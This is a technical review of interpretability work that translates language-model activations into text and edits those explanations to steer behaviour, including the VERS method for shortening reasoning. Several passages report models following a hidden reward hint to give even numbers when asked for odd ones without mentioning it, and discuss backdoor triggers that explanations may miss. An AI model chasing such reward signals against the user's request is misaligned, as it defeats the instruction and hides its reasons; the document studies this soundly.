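Chalnev compared descriptions with linear probes in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. There were six yes/no tasks. The probe worked on the raw activation from Qwen3-8B, while the language model GPT-5 had to answer the same question from the description. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results for activations at the last token of each text:

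| Task | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The linear probe did better in every comparison. The gap was small for broad topics, as one would expect if descriptions convey gist, but very large for the language of the text, which the probe identified almost perfectly and which was missing from the original descriptions altogether. Chalnev suspected that the cause was training on English alone, and a version trained on several languages reached 78.5%.

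The comparison favours the probes. Each probe was trained on labelled examples of the question it had to answer, whereas the description was limited to 128 tokens and written without information about what GPT-5 would be asked. A probe is the better tool for someone who already knows the question. A description may mention something nobody thought to ask about, but none of the six tasks tests that advantage.

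In Chalnev's arithmetic test, the target model processed expressions such as "4 * 7 =", and the verbalizer described the activation just before the answer. When the product had two digits, none of 50 descriptions contained the right answer. About half contained its first digit, but the verbalizer tended to write numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 whatever the problem was. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time, so the activations held that information even when the descriptions left it out.

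The activation contained the digit, but the text description did not preserve it. In the web-text audit, most of the details were already missing from the activation. One possible reason is that the model was about to use the digit, while a city mentioned several sentences earlier may not affect the next word.

Bazzani and Mossing give two possible reasons why the verbalizer leaves out information that is present. Training may not reward reporting it, or the verbalizer may not have learned how to report it despite the reward. They suspect the first reason applies to mathematical methods and book periods, whose scores fell during long training. Scores for secret words and for concepts the researchers inserted kept rising for most of training, which suggests that the verbalizer was still learning to report them. More training would help in the second case but could make the first worse.

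Making information easy to find in a model's activations doesn't guarantee that it will appear in the text description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* gave the small model Pythia-160M extra training that kept chosen words easy for a probe to find in its activations. Of the words that the verbalizer then reported, 44% to 63% had occurred in the recent text. A probe set to find the same share of the words as the verbalizer did was right about 80% of the time. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for true statements closed the gap.

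### What the design leaves out

Some information would be lost even with a perfect FVE. The rescaling discards length, so two activations that point the same way count as identical. Length still affects the target model's computation, because an update of a given size from a later block turns a short vector further than a long one.

The score also covers only one layer. The claim-flipping study took 316 false claims for which the correct detail was a single token and looked for that token with the logit lens, which converts an activation into a ranked list of tokens. The correct token was among the top 50 in 0.6% of cases at the layer the pair reads, and in 10.1% at layer 27, close to the output. A pair trained on a later layer might therefore get a few more details right, though most of the correct tokens weren't in the top 50 at any layer.

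An explanation covers the activation at one position, but attention can draw on those at every earlier position. The information is spread unevenly across these positions. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, most descriptions covered only the words just before the activation, but those at full stops often resembled a summary of the whole sentence. Someone who sampled a token in the middle of the sentence would miss that summary.

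### What may resist words

Some information might never appear in an explanation, however long it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden rule planted in training that makes a model behave differently when a certain trigger appears. A model with a backdoor may be unable to state its trigger, even though tools that analyse the activations directly can detect it. The verbalizer is a copy of the target model, so it could be unable to state the trigger too. The researchers call this concern speculative and say it doesn't appear to have hindered their audits so far. But audits are a weak check on this, because an auditor who relies on explanations can't notice what they are unable to express.

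Other work from Anthropic lends some support to this worry. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a model's internal activity with a mind in which only a small part of the processing is open to deliberate thought and speech. According to *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, the directions that the model can put into words account for 6% to 7% of an activation's energy (its squared length). The post splits the reconstruction score into a part inside these directions and a part outside them. The inside part was nearly at its maximum when joint training began, and about 95% of the improvement from training came from the outside part.

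The reconstructor can fill in much of an activation by association. Given a quoted phrase and a genre, it can produce whatever else usually accompanies them, including structure that no sentence mentions. This raises the FVE without showing that the explanations have started to describe the part of the activation that words cannot express. Some of the returned vector is the reconstructor's guess about typical activations rather than anything the text conveyed, and such guesses would tend to leave out a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million.

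### Close vectors, different behaviour

A more demanding test is to put the reconstruction into the target model and see whether the model still behaves the same way. EleutherAI tried this before NLAs existed, using a sparse autoencoder for layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B with a dictionary of 131,000 directions, about 50 of which were active at any time. EleutherAI planned to give a second language model the written interpretation of each direction, have it judge from the text whether and how strongly the direction was active, and build the activation from those judgements.

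In preliminary experiments this almost completely destroyed the model's performance. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly identified fewer than half of the active directions and about 90% of the inactive ones. With 131,000 directions, a 10% error rate switches on about 13,000 that should be off, far more than the 50 that should be on. EleutherAI estimated that the judge would need to be right about at least 99.9% of the inactive directions. The written interpretations gave some idea of when a direction was active but very little of how strongly, as the judge's guesses about strength, on a scale from 0 to 9, had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values.

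An NLA avoids the multiplication problem because its reconstructor produces the whole vector at once and is trained on true activations. But that training still scores reconstructions by their distance from the originals, which weights all directions equally, even though the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others.

Cosine similarity can be a poor measure of whether a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. In a made-up example, the activation is (0.1, 0.995) and the later layers respond only to the first number. The reconstruction (−0.1, 0.995) then reverses the behaviour despite having a cosine of 0.98 with the original, while (0.1, −0.995) leaves the behaviour unchanged despite a cosine of −0.98.

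Real models show a milder version of this. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave models ethical dilemmas people had posted about themselves, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. They kept the model's response fixed and trained a small module to edit the activations at a middle layer, so that a model given one prompt would behave as if it had received the other. They trained one version of the module to match the other prompt's activations and another to match the next-token probabilities.

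Each version's score is the share of the difference in next-token probabilities that it removed. On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the version trained on probabilities removed 47.8%. The version trained on activations removed only 20.4%, even though it came closer to the target activations. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, training on activations could leave the probabilities further from the target than making no edit.

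Unlike an NLA, the module has no text in the middle and edits every position rather than one, so the percentages don't apply to NLAs. But the training objective is much the same, and the result is a good reason not to assume that a high FVE predicts how well a reconstruction will work inside the model.

Im and colleagues also found that the suggestion influenced the response through many positions in the question itself and many others at filler tokens such as indents, line breaks and punctuation. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that its Gemma 3 12B pair had its largest reconstruction errors on whitespace and punctuation. Its explanation is that a word like "rhythmic" reveals most of what the model is representing, whereas a space could accompany almost anything.

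## How an edited description becomes an intervention

The two best-known editing experiments each steer at a single token, a line break in one and a closing angle bracket in the other. The Gemma 3 12B pair reconstructs activations poorly at whitespace and punctuation. If Claude's pairs do too, an edit at these tokens has to work despite a poor reconstruction. The standard procedure therefore uses only the difference between two reconstructions and never inserts a reconstruction itself into the target model.

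### From two texts to one vector

As before, z is the explanation of an activation h, and R is the reconstructor. Let z′ be the same text after someone has edited it. The edit direction is

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

and the target model continues its forward pass with

h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

in place of h. Dividing Δ by its own length gives a vector of length 1, and multiplying by α‖h‖ stretches that to a chosen share of the activation's length. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as h, whatever the edit was.

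To see what the subtraction achieves, scale the activation to length 1 and write each reconstruction as the right answer plus an error. R(z) is h + e. R(z′) is h′ + e′, where h′ is the activation that the edited text ought to produce. Then

Δ = (h′ − h) + (e′ − e)

If the two errors are equal, they cancel, leaving only the intended change. Direct patching, which replaces h with R(z′), puts all of e′ into the model, and this error can be large. A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.85, as in the earlier worked example, has an error 0.55 times as long as the activation. Patching in that reconstruction would rotate the activation by 32 degrees even if the description were unedited.

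The errors cancel to the extent that the two texts share them. Whatever the verbalizer left out of z is also missing from z′, and any false detail that the editor leaves alone is in both. For example, the explanation in the couplet experiment quotes a line beginning "Wearing my white jacket" that isn't in the prompt. Anthropic uses this line to show that explanations can contain invented details. Since the line is the same in both versions, the subtraction should remove most of its effect on the reconstruction. A complete rewrite of the explanation would lose this advantage.

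Adding a direction also preserves the parts of h that the description omits, except where the added vector disturbs them. Chalnev's descriptions, for instance, left out the language of the text and the digits of an upcoming answer. Direct patching with such a description would replace that information with whatever the reconstructor filled in.

The rescaling magnifies the leftover error along with the intended change, and it makes a trivial edit steer as strongly as a drastic one. Suppose the leftover error has length 0.1 and is at right angles to the intended change. If the intended change has length 0.2, steering at α = 0.5 adds 0.45 in the intended direction and 0.22 of error. If the intended change has length 0.05, it adds 0.22 in the intended direction and 0.45 of error.

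Weak edits may be common, since only 2.1% of single changes in the claim-flipping audit made the reconstruction clearly worse. The audit doesn't measure the length of Δ directly, though, because a reconstruction can change without getting further from h. Anyone editing an explanation can check the length of Δ before rescaling it, and a very short Δ suggests that the edit is weak.

A difference in length between the two reconstructions can also distort Δ, because *VERS* subtracts them without first scaling them to equal length. If one is longer, part of Δ points along the direction they share, so some of the steering changes the activation's length rather than its direction.

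### How far the push turns the activation

Suppose Δ is at right angles to h. The activation and the added vector then form two sides of a right-angled triangle, and the activation turns by the angle whose tangent is the strength α. A strength of 0.25 turns it by about 14 degrees and lengthens it by 3%, a strength of 0.5 turns it by about 27 degrees and lengthens it by 12%, and a strength of 1 turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41%.

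Some edit directions lean backwards, partly against h. If both reconstructions have length 1, the lean depends on how well each matches the activation:

cosine of h and Δ = (cosine of h and R(z′) − cosine of h and R(z)) / ‖Δ‖

The component of Δ along h is negative whenever the edit makes the reconstruction worse, and changing a grounded claim does this by definition. The component can be small. If an edit lowers the match from 0.85 to 0.80 and moves the reconstruction by 0.4, Δ is at 97 degrees to h, and α = 0.5 turns the activation by 28 degrees, compared with 27 if Δ were perpendicular to h. The subtraction is still useful because it removes some of the old content (the rabbit) while adding the new (the mouse).

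A turn of 27 degrees is a strong push. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea that it was being tested, a strength of 0.1 generally kept its output coherent. They added the vectors at every layer, where small pushes accumulate, so 0.1 isn't a limit for a single-layer edit. *VERS* used α = 0.25 to test single edits because stronger pushes suppressed the behaviour under study even with control edits.

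The intervention adds a vector to the activation at one token position in one layer, and the layers above compute that position from the sum. The change can affect later tokens only if they attend to that position in those higher layers. If the model gets the relevant information from another token, or has already collected it in a lower layer, even a perfect edit may have no effect.

### A couplet that ends in "mouse"

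The couplet comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the study that also turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". The researchers gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found that features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features and injecting others changed the ending, but only when done at the line break.

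Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Opus 4.6, which continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They were testing whether the plan described in the explanation had any causal connection to the line the model then wrote, not trying to beat existing steering methods.

The explanation at the line break mentions a rabbit in each of its five paragraphs, about a dozen times in total. It describes a humorous animal verse and suggests several possible endings. It also incorrectly gives the final token as "rabbit". The first line ends in "grab it", but "rabbit" is the word the model was about to use.

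The researchers changed the rabbit words to their mouse equivalents throughout, including "habit" to "house", and added the edit direction only at the line break. They left the prompt unchanged, so it still mentioned a carrot and its first line still ended in "grab it", which rhymes with neither "mouse" nor "house".

At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common, in roughly equal numbers, and one steered couplet ended "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But fewer than 80% of the completions ended in either word, and the researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some completions contained the new word but were partly incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Another added a remark about intended humour after "mouse".

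An edit counts as successful here if the model used a word from it, even though the couplet no longer rhymes. Conflict between the injected plan and the existing text may explain some of the odd completions, since every later token could still attend to "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have rebuilt it badly.

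Experiments on open models support the explanations about layers and tokens. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) did not translate activations into text. They ran a model on two opening lines with different rhymes, then copied the real activation at the line break from one run into the other. In Gemma 3 27B, this worked best at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of completions overall to the other rhyme, with rates from 40% to 90% across five pairs of prompts.

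In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the same swap had almost no effect at any layer, even though a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Gemma also relied on the last word until around layer 30, then switched to the line break. Five attention heads accounted for most of the switch. *What's the plan?* (2026) used ordinary steering vectors and found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters keep the rhyme information at the last word.

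So a real activation, with no reconstruction error, redirected the rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer of the one large model where the line break mattered. Models may differ a great deal, but about half the time doesn't look low for an edit that went through English. The results also matter for repeating the experiment with the released pairs. The pair for Gemma 3 27B reads layer 41, eight layers above the peak. For Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the Llama model that Ma and Rui tested, the last word of the line may be a better target than the line break.

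### Replacing the activation outright

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried direct patching on the couplet, replacing the activation at the line break with

‖h‖ × R(z′) / ‖R(z′)‖

The intervention is a vector reconstructed from the edited description and rescaled to the original activation's norm. It has been described as a more precise alternative to steering. It has no strength to tune, and it sets the activation to the state the edited text describes rather than shifting it in that direction.

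The intervention did not change the behaviour of Opus 4.6. It consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when applied with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

The failure on Opus is surprising because patching imports the whole reconstruction error, which one might expect to disturb the couplet even without producing a mouse. Opus may hardly use this vector when it chooses the rhyme, but then it is unclear why adding the edit direction to the same vector worked half the time.

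One possible explanation is that steering enlarges the edit, while direct patching applies it at its natural size. If the two reconstructions have a cosine of 0.98, they are 0.2 apart, and steering at α = 0.5 makes that difference two and a half times as large. A change that large could have an effect even where ordinary variation in the vector has almost none. This would fit both results, but neither experiment tested it.

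If this is right, the successful steering is weaker evidence about how Opus normally plans a rhyme than the patching result is for Haiku. An edit that works only when amplified shows that the direction can influence the output, but it takes an edit that works at its natural size to show that the model responds to states it might plausibly be in.

The Haiku result also shows that direct patching can work despite reconstruction errors. It suggests that the choice of layer matters more, but the comparison changes both the model and the layer, so it can't show that a pair trained on a different layer would succeed on Opus.

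### From reward to penalty

The rhyme experiment has another weakness. The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made "mouse" more likely, whether or not the original explanation had described a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which the edit doesn't contain the answer.

The setting comes from Jenny Nitishinskaya and Bronson Schoen's post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. The system prompt contains a line of code, between two tags, that defines a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. The user then asks for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the code, but with it the model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

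The post reports that training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, like Opus, followed such hints, and did so more often as reinforcement learning went on. The late checkpoint sometimes followed them even when the instructions said that doing so would be misaligned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a late training checkpoint, asked for a random odd number, returned 4 because a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even outputs.

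The explanations of Opus's activations mentioned that even numbers were rewarded and that the exchange might be an alignment test. They also described the model as considering both odd and even answers. The researchers intervened at the ">" that closes the tag in the system prompt, where the information about the reward was especially strong. They changed mentions of reward to penalty, so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized".

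They did this for five separately sampled explanations of the same activation, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at that one token. Then they repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations. If the errors left after subtraction are unrelated across the five vectors, averaging reduces them to about 45% of their original size (one divided by the square root of five) while preserving the change from reward to penalty, which all five share.

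The steered model gave odd numbers much more often, and the edit raised the rate more than a random vector did. Every answer was still a number, so the intervention didn't work by making the model incoherent.

This is better evidence than the mouse example for two reasons. First, a vector that merely promoted the new words in the edit would make the model more likely to write "penalty", not 37. To get from a penalty on even numbers to an odd answer, the model has to apply the edited information to its choice. Second, the tag comes before the user's request, so the activation there can't contain a number chosen in response. The edit must have changed something that influences the choice later.

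It is less clear that Opus came to represent even numbers as penalized. The edit direction removes "reward" as well as adding "penalty", and removing the reward might be enough, because Opus also gives an odd number when the prompt has no reward. Asking for any integer could separate these explanations, since Opus would then have a particular reason to prefer odd numbers only if it represented even ones as penalized.

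The random vector is also a fairly weak control. It rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect, but a random direction may be largely unrelated to anything the model uses. An unrelated edit to the same explanation would be a stricter comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures the model's latent belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of the task instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output, would respond to the steering in the same way.

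The behaviour itself is fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the code dramatically changed how often Opus gave even answers, as did small details of the prompt and the numerical details of how the forward pass was computed. The setup did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface, which the researchers link to the setup's sensitivity to sampling settings. They acknowledge that the fragility may reflect a toy setting that doesn't produce robust behaviour.

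When a model is this close to switching between two answers, a small intervention may be enough to switch it. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about whether a similar edit could change a firmly trained habit. But this instability doesn't explain why the edit did better than the random vector, since both acted on the same behaviour.

### Testing the arithmetic with word analogies

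Steering by edited text assumes that a difference in wording corresponds to a matching difference between activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the reverse, which is whether a difference between activations leads to the right difference in wording. They used analogies of the kind "man is to king as woman is to queen". For this example, the calculation would be

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

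where h(king) is the activation for "king". They then gave the composed vector to the verbalizer and checked whether its explanation contained the missing word, here "queen". The composed vector has the same form as a steered activation, since it is the activation for "woman" plus a direction from "man" to "king".

The test used 30,176 analogies built from 573 word pairs, including capitals, currencies, plurals and past tenses. The researchers ran it on all four released pairs and sampled four explanations of each vector. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of explanations contained the missing word, depending on the model. The subtracted word almost never appeared.

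Some of these answers might not need the arithmetic, since the activation for "Baghdad" alone could lead the verbalizer to write "Iraq". When the researchers considered only analogies where the third word alone never produced the answer, the rate was still 77% to 82%. The verbalizer might also have reached the answer by naming one of the added words and then writing a related word. But explanations that mentioned neither added word contained the answer even more often, in 91% to 95% of cases.

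The result depended heavily on the token. The researchers also took activations from the formatting tokens that follow the word and mark the start of the assistant's reply. This is how often the explanations contained the missing word at each position:

| Model | The word itself | Start of the reply | Role name | Final line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 53.7% | 1.5% | 5.2% |
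| Gemma 3 12B | 86.5% | 73.5% | 0.6% | 14.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.5% | 84.3% | 0.7% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.7% | 92.9% | 0.1% | 87.2% |

The answer almost disappeared in every model at the role name, the word that identifies the speaker as the assistant. One token later, it returned strongly in Llama but only weakly in the others. An editor who picks the wrong token might find no mention of a concept that appears clearly in the explanation for a neighbouring token.

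The analogies are also easier than some other uses of vector arithmetic. Adding two activations and subtracting one leaves a single copy of whatever all of a model's activations have in common, so the result still resembles an ordinary activation. Subtracting one activation from another removes that common part, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues suspect that this makes the result unfamiliar to the verbalizer. They trained the Qwen verbalizer further on a mixture of analogies and differences between fine-tuned models and their originals. On models not used in this training, the share of explanations that named a secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%.

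None of this tests the reconstructor, on which editing depends. Even if the verbalizer describes differences between activations well, the reconstructor could reproduce them badly. When Lin and Chanin gave a reconstructor the labels of single dictionary directions, its outputs matched those directions poorly, which is a reason not to assume it is accurate. A more direct test would change "king" to "queen" in an explanation and compare the edit direction with the true difference between the two words' activations.

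## One edit reused across many problems: the VERS experiments

The rhyme and reward edits each changed one token of one prompt. Ihor Vitenko's *VERS* (Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer), published in November 2026, is the most extensive test so far of steering by edited explanations. Vitenko combined edits at 35 points in a single piece of reasoning into one vector, then added that vector repeatedly while models solved thousands of other maths problems. The goal was to make the models use fewer tokens checking their own work.

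Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and checks take up much of it. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) separates rethinks, which revise the approach, from rechecks, which go over a result the model already has, and classifies about 40% to 58% of reflective steps as rechecks. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), reflection mostly confirms an earlier answer and adds little accuracy for the tokens it uses. Removing only the checks that change nothing would make these models cheaper to run without reducing accuracy, but VERS also removes most of the useful checks.

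### From 35 doubts to one direction

Vitenko trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model, at layer 20 of 28. Its FVE is 0.63 on web and chat text, which it was trained on, but only 0.30 on activations from the middle of reasoning, which it was not. The first figure is at the low end of the range for Anthropic's NLAs. With an FVE of 0.30, reconstructions would be poor replacements for the activations, but VERS uses only the differences between reconstructions.

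The 35 points come from a correct solution to a competition problem about the area of a heptagon. Vitenko chose it from 42 correct solutions because it contained the most expressions of doubt. Each point is the last token of a paragraph, and the next paragraph opens with a word such as "Wait" or "But". At one of them, the model has just found that the area it calculated for a quadrilateral, 624, doesn't match the 288 given in the problem. The explanation for that point correctly describes a contradiction in the solution, but it also quotes a sentence that the solution doesn't contain.

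The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what text comes next. Vitenko replaced it with the same template at all 35 points, predicting a sentence such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." The rest of the explanation stayed as it was. (Vitenko did not test whether the verbalizer's explanations are needed at all.) Each point i then has its own edit direction Δᵢ, and averaging them gives the VERS direction:

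N = (sum of Δᵢ / ‖Δᵢ‖ over the 35 points), rescaled to length 1

While a model reasons, VERS replaces the activation h with h + α‖h‖N at every paragraph break from the 256th token on. For Qwen3-1.7B, α is 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation. Neither translator runs during generation, so the method needs very little compute once N exists.

One solution was enough to build N. Directions built from up to 297 solutions, or from other points, had cosines of 0.93 to 0.999 with one another and shortened answers about as much. Rewording the template changed the direction much more. Five paraphrases that a person would take to mean the same thing gave directions with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.754, or about 41 degrees apart. These directions are still closely related, since two random directions in this 2,048-dimensional space would have a cosine near 0.

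Edit directions are probably this sensitive to wording because they are made by subtraction. Paraphrased explanations kept 89% of their reconstruction score in the claim-flipping study, so rewording may shift a reconstruction only slightly. But an edit direction is a small difference between two reconstructions, so the same shift is large by comparison. Vitenko dealt with the problem by keeping the wording fixed, and compared only the vectors from the paraphrases, not their effects on behaviour.

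### One edit at one paragraph break

Before averaging anything, Vitenko tested whether single edits did what their text described. The test used 200 correct solutions, with one break before an ordinary paragraph and one before a "Wait" paragraph in each. At each break, Vitenko added the vector from that break's own edited explanation, once, at a strength of 0.25. Some edits inserted the continue template and others a doubt template, which predicted "Wait, let me double-check that." The model then wrote 60 more tokens. This is how often the first sentence of the next paragraph contained a doubt word:

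| Paragraph after the break | No vector | Random vector of the same length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Opens with "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

The doubt edit quadrupled the rate of doubt where it was rare, and the continue edit lowered the rate where doubt was almost certain. The two edits also serve as controls for each other, because they replace the same paragraph of the same explanation and differ only in the inserted text. Together, these results are better evidence than the comparison with random vectors alone.

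The doubt edit has the same weakness as the mouse edit, though. It contains the word "Wait", and the test counts words like "Wait", so a vector that merely promoted that word would pass. The continue edit contains no doubt word, but promoting "Therefore" would also make "Wait" less likely.

Choosing points by keyword can be unreliable. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model continue ten times from each of 541 points where a keyword had marked the start of a reflective step. At 93.3% of the points, the reflection did not recur consistently, and on average it appeared in about one continuation in six. But in Vitenko's test, the unsteered model doubted again 96.5% of the time when it continued from just before a "Wait" paragraph. Those points look far more dependable, although the 35 used for N also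 include weaker markers such as "But".

The explanations also contain some information about upcoming doubt, despite the poor FVE. In 289 correct solutions, the word "Wait" appeared in 43.6% of explanations at breaks before a "Wait" paragraph, but in 1.7% of those before an ordinary paragraph.

### Shorter answers and lost accuracy

On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, VERS cut the number of tokens Qwen3-1.7B generated by 45.8%. Accuracy started at 90.3% and fell by 0.82 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.42. On MATH-500, a harder set of 500 problems, VERS cut tokens by 31.3% and accuracy fell by 3.05 points. Vitenko had decided in advance that the loss would be acceptable only if its whole interval stayed within 2 points. VERS met that standard on GSM8K but not on MATH-500.

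Adding random vectors of the same length at the same breaks made MATH-500 answers 5% to 8% longer, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the shortening. The effect also didn't wear off in an earlier test on 120 questions, where almost no steered paragraphs opened with doubt through the fiftieth paragraph.

Although the vector is as long as the activation, its effect on token probabilities was mostly limited to the token right after each steered break. Vitenko replayed 789 steered answers, 1.93 million tokens in total, with and without the vector. It changed the probability of the token right after a steered break by a median factor of nearly 800. Among all the other tokens, 99.1% had probabilities within about 20% of their unsteered values.

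VERS therefore seems to work mainly by changing how paragraphs open. Once a paragraph begins with the next step instead of "Wait", the new text keeps the model going that way with little further help from the vector. This effect is narrower than "steering how a model reasons" suggests.

N still does more than suppress doubt words. Vitenko compared it with D, a difference-of-means direction computed without an NLA. D is the average activation before ordinary paragraphs minus the average before "Wait" paragraphs, taken from 297 correct solutions. In one test on 150 questions, with both directions at the same strength, each removed about 90% of the paragraphs containing doubt words, but N shortened the median chain of thought by 55% and D by 27%. This may be because the template for N describes a total about to be calculated, which may push the model towards finishing, but Vitenko didn't test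 this.

With each direction at its own chosen settings, D saved 20.1% of tokens on MATH-500 and lowered accuracy by 1.45 points, so it saved fewer tokens but lost less accuracy. A plain instruction to solve the problem concisely and avoid repetition saved 23.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. On GSM8K, the same instruction saved 34.9% with no clear change in accuracy. On a subset of 322 questions that included every question the model had failed in an earlier screening, the instruction raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while VERS left it about the same.

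The instruction is a serious alternative because it is also plain English that anyone can inspect. But when Zhuang and colleagues built a vector from the difference between activations with and without "use less reflection" in the prompt, it barely changed the length or accuracy of the answers.

### Against SEAL and early stopping

Vitenko also ran two published methods on 400 more questions from the MATH test set. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a difference of means. It sorts paragraphs by keyword into those that carry out the solution and those that check it or change approach, then adds the difference between the two groups' average activations at paragraph breaks.

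The other method, DEER, comes from *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025). Whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait", DEER makes it try an answer. If the model assigns high enough probabilities to that answer's tokens, DEER ends the reasoning. Otherwise, the reasoning resumes. Vitenko counted the discarded trial answers toward DEER's compute use. The comparison also included a ban on starting paragraphs with words such as "Wait" and "But", applied at the same breaks as VERS. The unsteered model solved 91.4% of these questions.

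| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VERS, α = 1 | 32.2% | −3.12 |
| VERS, α = 0.5 | 29.8% | −1.62 |
| Word ban at the same breaks | 24.8% | −2.62 |
| SEAL, default strength | 16.4% | −1.06 |
| SEAL, tuned strength | 18.6% | −1.75 |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.94 |

Half-strength VERS kept most of the reduction in length with about half the loss of accuracy. Its answers were clearly shorter than those from both the word ban and tuned SEAL, without a clear loss of accuracy against either. DEER shortened answers more than full-strength VERS with about the same accuracy, so VERS is not the obvious choice for someone who only wants shorter answers.

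Both rival methods did better in their original papers. Chen and colleagues reported that SEAL raised accuracy on MATH-500 by up to 11 points, and Yang and colleagues reported average gains of 1.7 to 5.7 points, with reasoning 31% to 43% shorter. The choice of model may account for much of the difference. SEAL's 11-point gain came on a model that solved only 67% of MATH-500 without steering, and the gain was just 0.6 points on a model that already solved 90.4%.

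Stopping a model's reasoning early can lower accuracy, so some of the checking that looks idle after it settles on an answer is evidently useful. On 387 development questions, Vitenko let Qwen3-1.7B reason until it gave the same answer at four consecutive paragraph breaks, then continued from that exact text in several ways. Compared with letting the model carry on, returning the settled answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, and ending the reasoning and having the model write up its answer lowered it by 3.9 points. Continuing with VERS cut the remaining reasoning by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points (interval −3.2 to +2.7).

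Counting doubt words is also a poor measure of how much checking remains. On one problem about the area of an ellipse, half-strength VERS removed every such word, but the model still made one geometric check. Under the word ban, the model kept checking in Chinese, which the English word list didn't cover.

### Moving the direction to larger models

An NLA for a large model takes a lot of compute to train, so Vitenko tried to reuse the one for Qwen3-1.7B. Vitenko ran the same text through Qwen3-1.7B and a larger Qwen3 model and collected about 47,000 pairs of activations at the same tokens. An affine map fitted to these pairs predicts the larger model's activation from the smaller model's. N is a difference, so the constant part of the map cancels and only the matrix applies to it. Each larger model also needed its own steering strength, which Vitenko chose on development questions.

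These are the results on the 400 MATH questions, from a separate run, and on 128 harder problems from the AIME, AMC and HMMT competitions:

| Model | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy (points) | Competitions: tokens saved | Competitions: accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
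| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The saving on MATH carried over well, even to a model more than a hundred times the size. Random directions sent through the same maps made answers longer. A difference-of-means direction built from each larger model's own activations saved less than the imported N, with savings of 26.7% on the 8B model and 25.9% on the 30B model. The small accuracy losses on MATH are weaker evidence because the larger models already solve 98% to 99% of these questions.

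Vitenko did not compare VERS with a stronger method published three months earlier. *Reflection Steering* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that difference-of-means directions mix reflection with general reasoning. Its method removes the component that reflective and ordinary steps share, then shrinks the part of the activation along the cleaned direction instead of adding a fixed vector. On a set of science questions, leaving the shared component in raised the saving from 20.9% to 43.4% but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

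Their full method saved 21.8% of reasoning tokens on MATH-500 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 6.6% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on Qwen3-30B-A3B fell by only 0.1 points. VERS saved about 30% on both models. The two studies used different questions and counted tokens differently, so these results don't show which method is better. VERS did better than the D directions, but those are a fairly simple baseline.

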